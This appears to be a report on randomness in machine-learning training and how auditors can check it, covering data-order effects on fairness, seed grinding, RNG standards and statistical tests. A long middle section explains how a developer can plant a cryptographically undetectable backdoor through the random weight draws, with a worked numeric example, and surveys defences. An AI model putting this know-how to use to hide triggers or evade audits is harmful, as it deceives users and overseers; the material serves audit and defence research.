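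Unlike a halving of accuracy, a one-point loss is not obviously abnormal. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) placed 100 chosen MNIST pictures at the start of training, and accuracy after five epochs fell from 95.93% to 95.04%. They ran each condition once, with one seed, and 50 chosen pictures did less damage than 20, so the drop could be ordinary variation.

Fairness varies more than accuracy, which makes it harder to judge. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network to predict whether a person had a high income and measured how differently its errors fell on men and women. Across 50 runs, the gap varied widely while overall performance stayed steady. The data order caused most of the variation. Runs with the same shuffles but different starting weights had fairness scores that rose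 and fell together from epoch to epoch (correlation 0.94). The correlation was 0.04 for runs with the same starting weights but different shuffles. The most recent batches mattered most, so one deliberately ordered final epoch could widen the gap with little effect on overall accuracy, even in models trained with methods meant to reduce bias.

The variation among honest runs also limits what seed grinding can achieve. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.0082 in the final error of a model with 300 million weights. If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 seeds would beat the average by about 3.2 standard deviations, or 0.027, but finding it would take 1,000 training runs. A developer who only wants a certain example early in the shuffle, as in the toy case of eight examples, needs almost no compute. A developer might avoid some of the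 retraining with a method like that of *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025), which studies the effect of order by predicting the weights another order would give.

Ganesh and colleagues found that fairness varied as much between the epochs of one run as between separate runs. An auditor who has the checkpoints can therefore estimate, with little computation, the range of fairness scores that honest training would produce, at least for models that read their data many times. But a developer could also train once, honestly, and release whichever late checkpoint has the most convenient fairness score, and recomputing the random draws would not reveal that choice.

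## Backdoors planted through the random numbers alone

The attacks described so far all leave traces that an auditor could notice, such as a suspicious grouping of negative weights or a class that the model names too often. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can plant a backdoor without leaving such traces, by running the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampering only with the random draws. No efficient test can find the backdoor, even if the tester has the weights, the data and the draws. The proof covers only simple networks and depends on an unproved assumption, although cryptographers already rely on it.

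In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on a set of applications. But the company keeps a secret key, and for a fee it uses the key to change a few details of an applicant's application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves the loan.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training program, which returns a model, with a dishonest one, which also returns a key. Anyone with the key can change an input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the two programs' models.

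More exactly, a test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter n, such as n³. For every efficient test, the probability of reporting a backdoor may differ between honest and dishonest models only by an amount that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every further power. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so the dishonest model must be about as accurate as the honest one.

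A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one by submitting inputs and seeing the answers. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true even when the tester has the complete model, including every weight.

A developer can give any model a black-box undetectable backdoor using digital signatures. The developer adds a small circuit that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit overrides the model's answer. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, so no feasible number of queries will find an input that triggers the circuit. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classifiers, in which checking the signatures added a lot of computation. But an auditor may find the circuit by reading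 the weights, and repeating the training will produce a model without it.

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve because every weight has to look like the product of honest training.

### How the backdoor works

The main construction uses random Fourier features, a method from 2007 for training networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit has a list of weights g, with one weight for each entry of the input, and an offset b between 0 and 1. The program draws the weights from the bell curve and the offset uniformly, and it never changes them afterwards. For an input x, the unit's output is

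φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g·x means multiplying each entry of the input by its weight and adding up the results. Training sets only the output weights, which say how much each unit counts. The model's answer is yes or no depending on whether the weighted sum of all the units is positive or negative.

A cosine written this way repeats whenever the amount in the brackets grows by 1, and it changes sign whenever that amount grows by ½. The dishonest developer picks a secret list of numbers k, as long as an input. It then draws each unit's weights so that g·k is almost exactly a half-integer, such as −0.5, 1.5 or 7.5. To use the backdoor, it adds k to an input. With g·k = j + ½ for some whole number j,

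cos(2π(g·(x + k) + b)) = cos(2π(g·x + b) + 2πj + π) = −cos(2π(g·x + b)).

The output of every unit changes sign, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips.

In a small example, inputs have two entries, the key is k = (1, 0.5), and the model has two hidden units. Unit 1 has weights (1.2, 0.6) and offset 0.1, and unit 2 has weights (−0.7, 0.4) and offset 0.35. The dot products of these weights with the key are 1.5 and −0.5. For the input (0.3, 0.2), the units give −0.876 and 0.187. If training has set the output weights to 0.8 and 0.5, the weighted sum is −0.607 and the model outputs no. Adding the key changes the input to (1.3, 0.7), which flips the signs of the units' values to 0.876 and −0.187. The weighted sum becomes 0.607 and the model outputs yes.

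In a real model the products are only close to half-integers, so each unit ends up slightly away from its exact opposite. The proof therefore assumes that no input lies extremely close to the line between yes and no. The answer may not flip for inputs that do.

The key in the toy example is larger than the input, but in a large model it can be small relative to the input. For inputs with 10,000 entries, the developer could use a key that changes only 100 of them and has a length (the square root of the sum of the squares) of 20. For comparison, Goldwasser and colleagues estimate that the changes that fool models without a backdoor have a length of around the square root of the number of entries, which is 100 here. A key that changes fewer entries is less conspicuous, but the proof then guarantees only as much secrecy as a problem of that smaller size provides.

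### Why tests do not find the key

The weights of one hidden unit are a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Honestly sampled points form a round cloud. Backdoored points form the same cloud, except that in one secret direction they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers, which is why the literature calls the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has 100 entries, neighbouring layers are only 0.05 standard deviations apart. An auditor who measured the points along exactly the secret direction would see the layers, but an error of three degrees would blur them together completely, and a space of 100 dimensions has far too many directions to try one by one.

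That doesn't rule out a cleverer method. For this the proof relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d numbers from the bell curve and z is a number between 0 and 1. Either z is purely random, or it follows the rule

z = γ(y·u) + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor of at least 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. The solver has to decide which of the two is the case. The dishonest weights are in effect those y for which the rule gives a z close to ½.

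Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices. A lattice is the set of all points reached by adding whole-number multiples of given vectors. Cryptographers believe that finding even an approximately shortest step between points in a high-dimensional lattice is infeasible, including for quantum computers, and they base post-quantum cryptography on this belief. An auditor could therefore turn any efficient test for the backdoor into an efficient quantum algorithm for these lattice problems.

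The assumption could still turn out to be false. It also concerns only what happens as the problem grows, so it can't be used to work out how large a particular model has to be before its key is safe. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* describes a version built using two ordinary Python libraries, with 64 input entries, 10 of them in the key, and 1,200 hidden units. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and an honest one 68.4%. The key flipped 87% of the answers when the products lay within about 0.1 of a half-integer, and 99.9% when the team tightened this to about 0.001. A random fake key flipped about half, as expected by chance. Six statistical tests, three on the weights and three on the model's behaviour, found no significant difference from an honest model.

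This shows that planting the backdoor takes no special cryptographic tools. It is much weaker evidence that the backdoor is hard to find, because the team ran only general-purpose tests and did not try to recover the key. They warn that they chose their sizes for convenience and have not shown them to be secure.

### Limits of the result

The proof needs a first layer that is random and stays fixed. Current language models normally adjust every layer in training, and each adjustment moves the products g·k away from the half-integers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor can survive further gradient training, and the team behind the Python version did not test it. (The signature backdoor does survive in most natural versions. Ordinary inputs never activate the circuit, so training has no reason to change its weights.)

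The key k is also easy to expose. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, and can then flip any other answer. An auditor who gets k can prove the tampering by multiplying k with the weights. In the Python version, the chance that 1,200 untampered units would all give products within 0.1 of a half-integer for a given key is less than 1 in 10⁸⁰⁰. Even without such a pair, an auditor with logs of the model's inputs might notice the same change recurring in unrelated inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues did not find a white-box undetectable backdoor whose key stays safe when others see the backdoor used.

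*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* reports a more basic problem that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that fool the cosine network even more effectively than the key does. Networks of this kind without a backdoor must have the same weakness, because otherwise the keyless attack would efficiently detect the backdoor. The undetectability result still holds, but the backdoor gives the developer little advantage over outsiders.

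### Extensions to other networks

Goldwasser and colleagues also give a construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The developer draws the weights from a bell curve that is slightly wider in one secret direction, which involves only a few input entries. Adding a multiple of that direction to an input raises the output of many units at once, which can push the total over the model's threshold. Finding the wider direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis, a problem that researchers believe is hard for different reasons than the lattice problems. The guarantee is weaker than for the cosine network, because a tester's advantage over guessing shrinks more slowly as the network grows than the usual cryptographic standard requires.

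*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a construction that allows many trained layers after the random one. The first layer is still fixed and drawn from the bell curve, and it has to compress its input, for example from 784 numbers to 256. The later layers may be trained freely as long as they neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The developer picks a secret list z of +1s and −1s and draws the first layer's weights so that the product of each unit's weights with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input then barely changes what the later layers receive. This backdoor makes two different inputs look the same to the model, while the 2022 backdoor makes two similar inputs get opposite answers. Under standard lattice assumptions, finding such a pair without z is infeasible, so here only the developer can do it.

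The hiding does not depend on assuming that certain problems are computationally hard. If the layer turns n numbers into m, even a tester with unlimited computing power gains an advantage over guessing of at most roughly √(m/n), which approaches zero as the compression gets stronger. This bound is weak at small sizes. A demonstration on pictures of clothing used n = 784 and m = 256, for which √(m/n) is 0.57, and the team left the exact figure for such cases to later work.

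A simple test, adding up the squares of all the weights in the layer, already does slightly better than chance there. For a layer without the backdoor, the total averages 200,704, with a standard deviation of about 634. The backdoor lowers the average by almost 256 because it removes nearly all the randomness in one direction. An auditor using only this test would be right about 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing, which is far too low to justify an accusation.

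In small experiments with matrices that turned 100 numbers into 10 to 30, the secret list gave results around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms without the list reached 0.03. But the team planted these backdoors more tightly than the theorem covers. At that tightness, the unlimited tester could tell the difference, and the team suggests but has not proved that a realistic one could not.

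Other researchers have turned to fully trained networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this is difficult because the weights of a trained network do not follow a known random distribution, so there is nothing definite to compare a suspicious model with. According to Eggen and colleagues, the paper's proof for image classifiers compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original to which the developer has added random noise. The proof does not cover the case where an auditor expects a model without added noise.

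Eggen and colleagues trained two common image networks, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer, each with an extra layer before the output. They stretched that layer's weights in a direction that separates two classes, then merged it into the output layer so that the network had its usual shape. A specially computed change to a picture makes the network switch it from one class to the other. None of five standard defences removed the backdoor without making the model useless. The team conjectures that the backdoor is undetectable, arguing that a tester would have to compare two unknown distributions.

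Both methods alter trained weights, so an auditor can catch them by replaying the training, because the stated data and draws will not reproduce the released model. This check doesn't work for the 2022 backdoor, because replaying the cosine network's training from the tampered draws reproduces the released model exactly.

Theorists have also constructed backdoors for some language models using program obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that reading it reveals nothing useful. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes these constructions as far from practical and notes that even the models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits.

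### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that users add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. For a model whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, averaging over noise with standard deviation σ guarantees that the outputs for two inputs differ by at most about 3.84/σ times the distance between them. For the key of length 20, keeping the difference below 0.5 would take a σ of about 154, and that much noise would obscure an input whose entries are around 1. Less noise might work in practice, but it wouldn't guarantee a difference below 0.5. A developer who knows how much noise the user will add can also compensate by using a larger key.

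*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by two members of the same team and others, points out that a malicious developer can also make the model wrong on every input near a chosen one, so that averaging over those inputs gives the wrong answer too.

Their alternative is to run the model only on random inputs, where it is usually right, and use those answers to work out the answer for the suspicious input. Suppose the true answers follow a straight-line rule, so that each entry of the input adds a fixed amount per unit. The user picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, chosen so that each point on its own looks like a typical input. The user runs the model on both points and extends the line through the two answers to the suspicious input. The user repeats this many times and takes the median result. The developer can't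 interfere much, because a backdoored model that passes an accuracy test has to be right on most typical inputs.

The method needs no new data, and the number of questions does not grow with the size of the input. But extending the line turns small errors in the two answers into large ones. For inputs with n entries, the basic version needs a model whose ordinary errors are 20n times smaller than the final error the user will accept. For a picture with 784 pixels, that is 15,680 times smaller. The team has related methods for polynomials and for some yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. All of them require the user to know roughly what form the true rule takes, which nobody knows for the tasks people give to language models.

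### Why the auditor has to know where the draws came from

Goldwasser and colleagues note that a mathematical proof that the developer ran the right algorithm on the right data would rule out their backdoor only if it also covered the source of the randomness. Inspecting the random numbers does not reveal the backdoor, as long as the lattice assumption holds.

However, the theorem assumes that the developer reveals the weights it drew, not a seed that generates them. If an auditor required all the draws to come from a standard generator and a 64-bit seed, the developer would need a seed that happens to produce the layered weights. In the Python version, seed grinding is even less likely to find such a seed than to find one that produces the rearranged starting weights of Grosse and colleagues.

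This protection disappears if the developer says that the starting weights came from thermal noise or the operating system and that it kept no seed. The auditor then has only the numbers, which is the situation the theorem describes. The protection also requires a short seed, because a program can set the Mersenne Twister's whole state directly. The scrambling is reversible, so a developer who chooses that state can dictate the first 624 outputs. A developer who designed the generator could hide similar freedom in it. An auditor can avoid these problems by fixing the generator in advance and having someone other than the developer supply the randomness.

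## Standards for random number generators and entropy sources

An auditor who wants to fix the generator in advance can choose one that a government agency has specified. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publish requirements for random number generators, and accredited laboratories test products against them. Both agencies wrote their requirements for cryptography, where the main danger is an outsider guessing a secret key. In a training run, the auditor may instead suspect the developer, who operates the generator and can see all its output.

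In NIST's SP 800-90 series, SP 800-90A specifies algorithms that expand a seed, SP 800-90B covers the noise that seeds come from, and SP 800-90C specifies how to combine the two. BSI covers the same topics in AIS 20 and AIS 31, which share a technical reference and are usually referred to jointly as AIS 20/31.

| Standard | Version in force | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-90A | Revision 1, June 2015 | NIST began work on Revision 2 |
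| SP 800-90B | First edition, January 2018 | NIST listed two errors and updated its list of approved conditioning functions |
| SP 800-90C | First edition, September 2025 | NIST published it and opened certification |
| AIS 20/31 | Version 3.0, September 2024 | BSI and NIST published a joint comparison of their standards |

### The approved algorithms

SP 800-90A covers CSPRNGs, which NIST calls deterministic random bit generators. *Getting Randomness Right* (McKay, 2026) lists the three that NIST currently approves. Hash_DRBG hashes a secret number, then the same number plus 1, plus 2 and so on, and outputs the hashes. HMAC_DRBG repeatedly applies a hash function with a secret key to its own last output. CTR_DRBG encrypts a counter under a secret key. It works much like Philox and ThreeFry, but uses a full-strength cipher such as AES. After each request, all three replace their secret values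 using a step that nobody can feasibly reverse.

Two of the required properties limit the damage if an intruder steals a generator's internal state. Backtracking resistance means the intruder can't work out earlier output. Prediction resistance means the intruder can't predict later output once the generator has taken in enough fresh entropy. In private training, backtracking resistance would protect the noise added before a break-in. The Mersenne Twister lacks this property. None of the default generators in PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and NumPy is on NIST's list.

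In 2015, NIST removed a fourth algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, whose design allowed for a secret key. According to NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* (2025), Revision 2 of SP 800-90A will add a generator built on SHAKE, a hash function that can produce output of any length. NIST collected comments until November 2025. Its staff were still discussing what would change in April 2026, according to the ICMC conference notice *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026).

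### Min-entropy

An algorithm can't make its output less predictable than its seed. The seed's unpredictability comes from a noise source, and McKay distinguishes two kinds. Physical sources, such as circuits that sample thermal noise, are designed to produce randomness. Non-physical sources, such as keystroke timing, are by-products of a computer's ordinary work and are hard to model mathematically.

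NIST's *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation*, which is SP 800-90B, measures unpredictability in min-entropy. If the most likely outcome has probability p, the min-entropy is

H = −log₂(p).

The min-entropy of a bit is H = −log₂(p), where p is the probability of its more likely value. A fair bit has p = 0.5, so H = 1. A bit that is 1 with probability 60% has H = −log₂(0.6) = 0.737. Its Shannon entropy, which averages over all outcomes, is 0.971. NIST uses min-entropy because an attacker will try the most likely value first. A device that needs a 256-bit seed would have to collect at least 348 of these biased bits.

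NIST defines entropy relative to what an observer knows before seeing the output. A seed from thermal noise can have 256 bits of min-entropy for an outsider but none for the developer who has read it. An auditor who distrusts the developer therefore can't rely on the 256-bit figure.

Most devices condition their raw noise, which means processing it to remove bias. Conditioning can increase the entropy per bit but not the total entropy. In von Neumann's method, the device takes bits in pairs, outputs 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and discards 00 and 11. With 60/40 bits, 01 and 10 each have a probability of 0.24, so the output is unbiased if the raw bits are independent. However, 100 raw bits yield only 24 output bits on average.

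NIST allows a device to claim full entropy, defined as at least 1 − 2⁻³² bits of entropy per bit, only if it uses a conditioning function from an approved list. The current list, in NIST's *Updates on Recently Approved Algorithms in Random Bit Generation Standards*, includes functions from the Ascon family, designed for small devices.

### How a laboratory validates an entropy source

The manufacturer first has to document how the noise arises, why it is unpredictable and how much min-entropy each sample should contain. NIST accepts a mathematical model of the physical process as support for the min-entropy figure but doesn't require one, while BSI requires one for physical sources. Barker, Kelsey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Standards on Random Number Generation*, a joint comparison by NIST and BSI staff, that trustworthy entropy estimates require knowledge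 of the physical process, and that statistics computed from the output alone can only serve as a sanity check.

The manufacturer then supplies at least a million raw samples, taken before any conditioning. The laboratory estimates their min-entropy in one of two ways. If the manufacturer argues that the samples are independent and identically distributed (IID), and statistical tests find no evidence against this, the laboratory only has to count the most common value and add a margin for sampling error. For a million bits of which exactly 60% are 1s, the margin raises the estimated probability of a 1 to 0.6013, which gives a min-entropy of 0.734 bits per sample. NIST (2025) lists two arithmetic errors in the 2018 text, one of them in the worked example of this method, but the corrections are not yet official.

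Counting how often each value appears can greatly overestimate entropy when samples depend on each other. A source that endlessly repeats 0, 1 would get an estimate of almost one bit per sample, although anyone could predict its output. For sources without a supported IID claim, the laboratory therefore runs ten estimators and takes the lowest result. Some of these test how well each sample can be predicted from earlier ones. The lag predictor, for instance, assumes that the next sample will match the one a fixed number of places back, so it would soon be right every time on the alternating source.

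The laboratory also has to rule out a source that looks random in one long run but starts in much the same way every time. The manufacturer restarts the device 1,000 times and records 1,000 samples after each restart. The laboratory arranges the samples in a grid, with one restart per row, and checks whether any value is too common in any row or column. If the device always began with a 1, the first column would hold 1,000 ones. A fair source would produce around 500, and the test allows about 570. The laboratory then repeats its entropy estimates on the rows and on the columns. If either result is less than half the original estimate, the source fails. Otherwise, NIST assigns the source the lowest of all the estimates, including the manufacturer's own.

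Finally the laboratory submits its report, and reviewers from the validation programme decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

A dishonest manufacturer could cheat because NIST assumes that the designer made a "good-faith effort". The laboratory may collect the samples itself or watch the manufacturer do so, but NIST also accepts samples that the manufacturer prepared alone, with a signed statement that it followed the documented procedure. A manufacturer could therefore submit the output of an ordinary PRNG, which would score close to one bit of entropy per bit of output. This matters most when the developer designs its own training chips.

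### Tests that run inside the device

Noise hardware can fail with age, heat or outside interference, so NIST requires devices to test their own raw samples continuously. NIST approves two tests for this and lets manufacturers substitute others that detect the same failures. Both are simpler than the tests in SP 800-22, NIST's collection for checking that bits look fair and independent. The SP 800-22 tests are unsuitable here because even raw noise from working hardware almost always fails them.

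The repetition count test raises an alarm when the same value appears C times in a row, where

C = 1 + ⌈−log₂(α) / H⌉.

H is the min-entropy per sample, α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm, and the brackets mean rounding up. With H = 1 and α = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, −log₂(α) is 20 and the cutoff is 21. The first sample can have any value, and each of the next 20 matches it with probability at most ½, so the probability of 21 equal samples is at most 2⁻²⁰. For the 60/40 bit, 20 / 0.737 is 27.1, which rounds up to 28, so the cutoff is 29.

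With α at about one in a million, one end of NIST's recommended range, a healthy source of fair bits producing a million samples a second would trigger a false alarm about every two seconds. With α = 2⁻⁴⁰, the other end of the range, the cutoff is 41 and false alarms would come about 25 days apart.

The repetition count test detects only near-total failure. NIST gives the example of a source with eight bits of entropy per sample and a cutoff of 6, so six identical samples in a row trigger a failure. If the source weakened to four bits, the test would take about a million samples to detect the change, because five matches in a row, each with probability 1/16, happen about once in 16⁵ tries.

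The adaptive proportion test detects less drastic failures than the repetition count test. For a source of single bits, it takes a window of 1,024 samples and counts how often the first value appears. At one bit of entropy per sample and the same false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm when the count reaches 589; a fair source averages about 512. If a fair source drifted to 60/40, more than half of all windows would raise the alarm, while the repetition count test would need over 100,000 samples on average to detect the change. *The SP800-90B Approved Health Tests and Their Cutoffs*, a conference presentation, points out that larger windows can make the adaptive proportion test more powerful but delay the alarm. A device doesn't have to hold back output while either test runs, so it may release some bad bits before it reports a fault.

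### Combining the parts, and what this means for replay

NIST completed the series with SP 800-90C on 25 September 2025. NIST's announcement, *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025), describes four designs. An RBG1 takes one seed from an outside generator. An RBG2 has its own entropy source and can draw on it when needed. An RBG3 adds fresh entropy to every output. An RBGC is part of a chain of generators on one computer, such as an operating system's generator that seeds an application's.

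More fresh entropy is better for most cryptography, but it makes it harder for an auditor to repeat the draws, because the developer has to record every new seed. McKay explains that an RBG2 has to take in fresh entropy or restart once it has produced 2¹⁷ bits (131,072). At 32 bits each, the billion or more draws for OPEN-1B's starting weights would use more than 240,000 seeds if the program requested them in small portions. With an RBG3, the developer would have to store about as much randomness as the generator produced.

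NIST's RBG1 construction suits a replayable run best. It can't reseed, so one seed determines all its output. It may also seed subordinate generators, which would let a developer use separate generators to shuffle the data and set the starting weights. But NIST requires the seed to stay secret, and an auditor needs to see it to replay the run.

The rules for RBGC also conflict with training practice because they forbid copying a generator or moving it to another computer. If a program splits into two processes, at least one must reseed before drawing again so that they don't produce the same numbers. A training program that saves its generator's state in a checkpoint and resumes on different machines breaks the rule against copying, but an auditor needs that saved state to replay the run.

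### The US validation programmes

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run two linked programmes. The first checks algorithms. A laboratory gives the manufacturer inputs, the manufacturer returns its generator's outputs, and the programme compares these with the correct outputs. The second certifies whole cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs the cryptography, under the FIPS 140-3 standard.

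According to NIST's *Entropy Validations* (2016, last updated May 2026), manufacturers have had to show since November 2020 that a module's entropy source meets SP 800-90B wherever that standard applies. Entropy sources now receive their own certificates, and complete generators can receive one under SP 800-90C. NIST's *Entropy Validation Announcements* explains that several modules can refer to one entropy certificate without new tests.

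An auditor has to read a certificate closely. In 2021 NIST validated some modules whose entropy sources met only part of SP 800-90B and marked their certificates with a warning. A certificate may also cover less than the product's name suggests. Intel's first entropy certificate covers only the parts of its random number generator that fall under SP 800-90B, according to *Entropy Source Validation (ESV) Certificate Issued for the Intel DRNG* by atsec, the testing laboratory that worked with Intel on the certificate.

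### Germany's AIS 20/31

BSI defines seven classes of generator rather than approving particular algorithms, and the manufacturer has to prove that a design meets the requirements of its class. In the classes for individual algorithms, for example, the internal state must be at least 246 bits long and normally contain at least 240 bits of min-entropy. The manufacturer also chooses the health tests and has to show that they suit the noise source.

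Barker and colleagues match six of the seven classes to NIST's designs, to help manufacturers meet the requirements of both systems with one product. DRG.3, for instance, is closest to RBG1, though DRG.3 permits reseeding and RBG1 doesn't. PTG.3, the strictest class, is closest to one form of RBG3.

Laboratories can use version 3.0 of the technical reference, but BSI was still finishing the accompanying instructions for evaluators as of November 2025, according to its *Notes on Application and Interpretation (AIS)*. BSI has also checked the Linux random number generator, from which many training programs take their seeds. Its 2025 overview lists the Linux versions that meet its requirements, under some assumptions about how the user has set up the system.

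### What a certificate covers

A certificate is good evidence that a particular module produces bits an outsider can't predict in the operating environments where the laboratory tested it. Unpredictability is the property that matters most for the privacy noise of a training run. An attacker who can guess a clock-based seed in ten seconds has no comparable way to predict the output of a certified generator.

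But the certificate applies only to the bits. A program can still make a mistake when it converts certified bits into Gaussian numbers, for example by leaving out a factor of 2 in the Box–Muller formulas. A certificate also doesn't prevent seed grinding, because a developer can request a thousand seeds from a certified source and keep the one it prefers. The training program may also take numbers from a certified module and then ignore them, or use them to shuffle the data but not to set the starting weights. To rule this out, an auditor needs evidence about the program itself.

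### Whether machine learning needs its own standard

No standards body appears to have issued a randomness standard for machine learning. NIST describes the SP 800-90 series as suitable for "cryptographic and non-cryptographic use", but its requirements cover only how random bits are generated, not how they are used. BSI's list of evaluation notes covers smartcards and digital tachographs but not model training. In 2023 Dahiya and colleagues urged NIST to update its guidance on testing random numbers for safety-critical machine learning.

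The best argument for a separate standard is that the same seed still gives different starting weights in different software. NIST's programme already tests generators by comparing their output with known answers. A standard for training could extend this method from bits to finished draws, for example by listing the first thousand Gaussian numbers and the shuffled order of a thousand documents for a given seed. Library maintainers could test their software against the list in minutes and would immediately find the missing 2. If developers also had to use a listed generator with a short seed, they would have almost no room to plant a backdoor like that of Goldwasser and colleagues.

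A standard for AI training could also specify when a developer must reveal a seed, which random draws each seed controls, and which draws need a secure generator. Cryptographic standards treat these questions differently or don't cover them.

One objection is that the secure part already exists, since developers who want unpredictable privacy noise can use CTR_DRBG today. Slow software and insecure defaults have held them back. Shuffles and starting weights rarely need protection from outsiders, so certified generators would slow training for little benefit. Standards are also slow to write. Thirteen years passed between the first version of SP 800-90A and the completion of the series, and in less time than that NumPy replaced both its default generator and its method for Gaussian numbers. The known answers would be hard to define as well, because chips round logarithms and cosines differently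 and the standard would have to fix the arithmetic to the last bit, though the OPEN-1B team managed this for one model. An official standard can also be compromised, as happened with Dual_EC_DRBG.

These are good reasons not to design and certify a new generator for machine learning. They are much weaker objections to publishing a list of correct generator outputs and requiring a record of seeds. Both measures would take library maintainers little work and could be updated with the software. But a developer could comply with both and still try a thousand seeds and use the best one, so the standard would also have to specify who picks the seed.

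## Statistical tests of random numbers and what they miss

An auditor who has a generator's output but no seed or certificate can still run statistical tests on the numbers. These tests find many accidental faults and some deliberate ones, provided the auditor has enough numbers and picks a test that suits the fault. They can't show whether somebody knew the numbers in advance.

### Counting ones

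The frequency test checks whether a sequence has about as many ones as zeros. For n bits, the auditor computes

s = |ones − zeros| / √n

and then

p = erfc(s / √2),

where erfc is a standard function that here gives the area in the two tails of the bell curve. The result, the p-value, is the probability that fair coin flips would come out at least this unbalanced.

Suppose 100 bits contain 60 ones and 40 zeros. Then s = 20/10 = 2 and p = 0.046, so 100 fair coin flips would be at least this unbalanced about once in 22 tries. The usual rule is to reject a sequence only if p is below 0.01, so this one passes. With 63 ones, s is 2.6 and p is 0.009, and the sequence fails.

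The rule will sometimes reject good output and sometimes accept bad output, which TU Graz's *Statistical tests for TRNG* (2022) calls Type I and Type II errors. The auditor sets the rate of wrong rejections by choosing the threshold. The rate of wrong acceptances depends on the fault and on the number of bits tested.

Suppose a faulty generator produces ones 50.1% of the time. Over 100 bits, it fails the test about 1.2% of the time, practically as often as a fair generator. Over n bits, it produces an average of 0.002n more ones than zeros, so s is about 0.002√n. This reaches 2.576, the value at which p is 0.01, at about 1.7 million bits. With that many bits, the auditor still detects the fault only half the time, because chance typically moves s up or down by about 1. Detecting it 99% of the time takes about 6 million bits, and detecting a bias one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as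 many.

### Collections of tests

The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on is predictable, but it gets the best possible score on the frequency test because it has equal numbers of 0s and 1s. It fails the runs test, which counts how often the bits change.

Testers therefore use collections of tests. The best known is NIST's *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators*, usually called SP 800-22, which has 15 tests. Some check for patterns that occur too often or repeat at regular intervals. The linear complexity test measures the length of the shortest simple feedback rule that reproduces the bits. Testers usually run each test on 1,000 sequences and expect at least 980 to pass, since about ten sequences from a fair generator fail by chance. NIST warns that no finite set of tests is complete, because there are infinitely many possible patterns.

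In the current edition of the suite's documentation, Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) state that testing can't replace cryptanalysis, the attempt to break the generator mathematically. NIST (2022) later decided to revise the document, in particular to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. Nobody had started on the draft at that time, and NIST's publication page still lists the 2010 edition, marked for revision. Riesinger and Fuß (2025), in *Testing the Tests*, found imprecise constants and wrong worked examples in that edition, and further faults in the official software.

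Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, called for NIST to withdraw SP 800-22 altogether. His best evidence comes from its appendix, which describes a sample generator that repeatedly cubes a 512-bit number and outputs the whole result each time. The last byte repeats every 16 outputs, yet the tests do not detect it. Anyone who sees a single output can compute all the later ones. Standard ciphers also pass with no secret seed, so a pass is poor evidence of security.

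Saarinen recommends checking for programming mistakes by comparing a generator's output with known correct values, as NIST's validation programme does. An auditor who doesn't have the seed, or who is testing hardware noise, has no such values and has to rely on statistical tests instead.

Two other collections, TestU01 and PractRand, are much more demanding. L'Ecuyer and Simard (2007) introduced the TestU01 software library and ran it on many widely used generators. Its largest battery, BigCrush, has 106 tests. PractRand, by Chris Doty-Humphrey, tests a generator's output, doubling the amount tested until a test fails or the user stops it. Testing more output helps because, as the arithmetic above shows, small faults show up only in long sequences.

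The Mersenne Twister fails several BigCrush tests, according to *TestU01*, a set of lecture slides from Florida State University. Each of its bits is an XOR of earlier bits. *It Is High Time We Let Go Of The Mersenne Twister* (2019) points out that tests for such linear relations would have exposed this flaw from the start, but few were publicly available in 1997. SP 800-22 also includes a linear complexity test, but its blocks of at most 5,000 bits are too short to reveal the Mersenne Twister's relations, which span almost 20,000 bits.

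New tests keep finding flaws that older ones missed. In *A PRNG Shootout*, Vigna reports several surprising results from a test he developed with David Blackman that looks for links between the number of ones in successive outputs. He advises programmers to use a stream cipher, a cryptographically secure generator, unless they have a good reason not to.

### Testing Gaussian numbers

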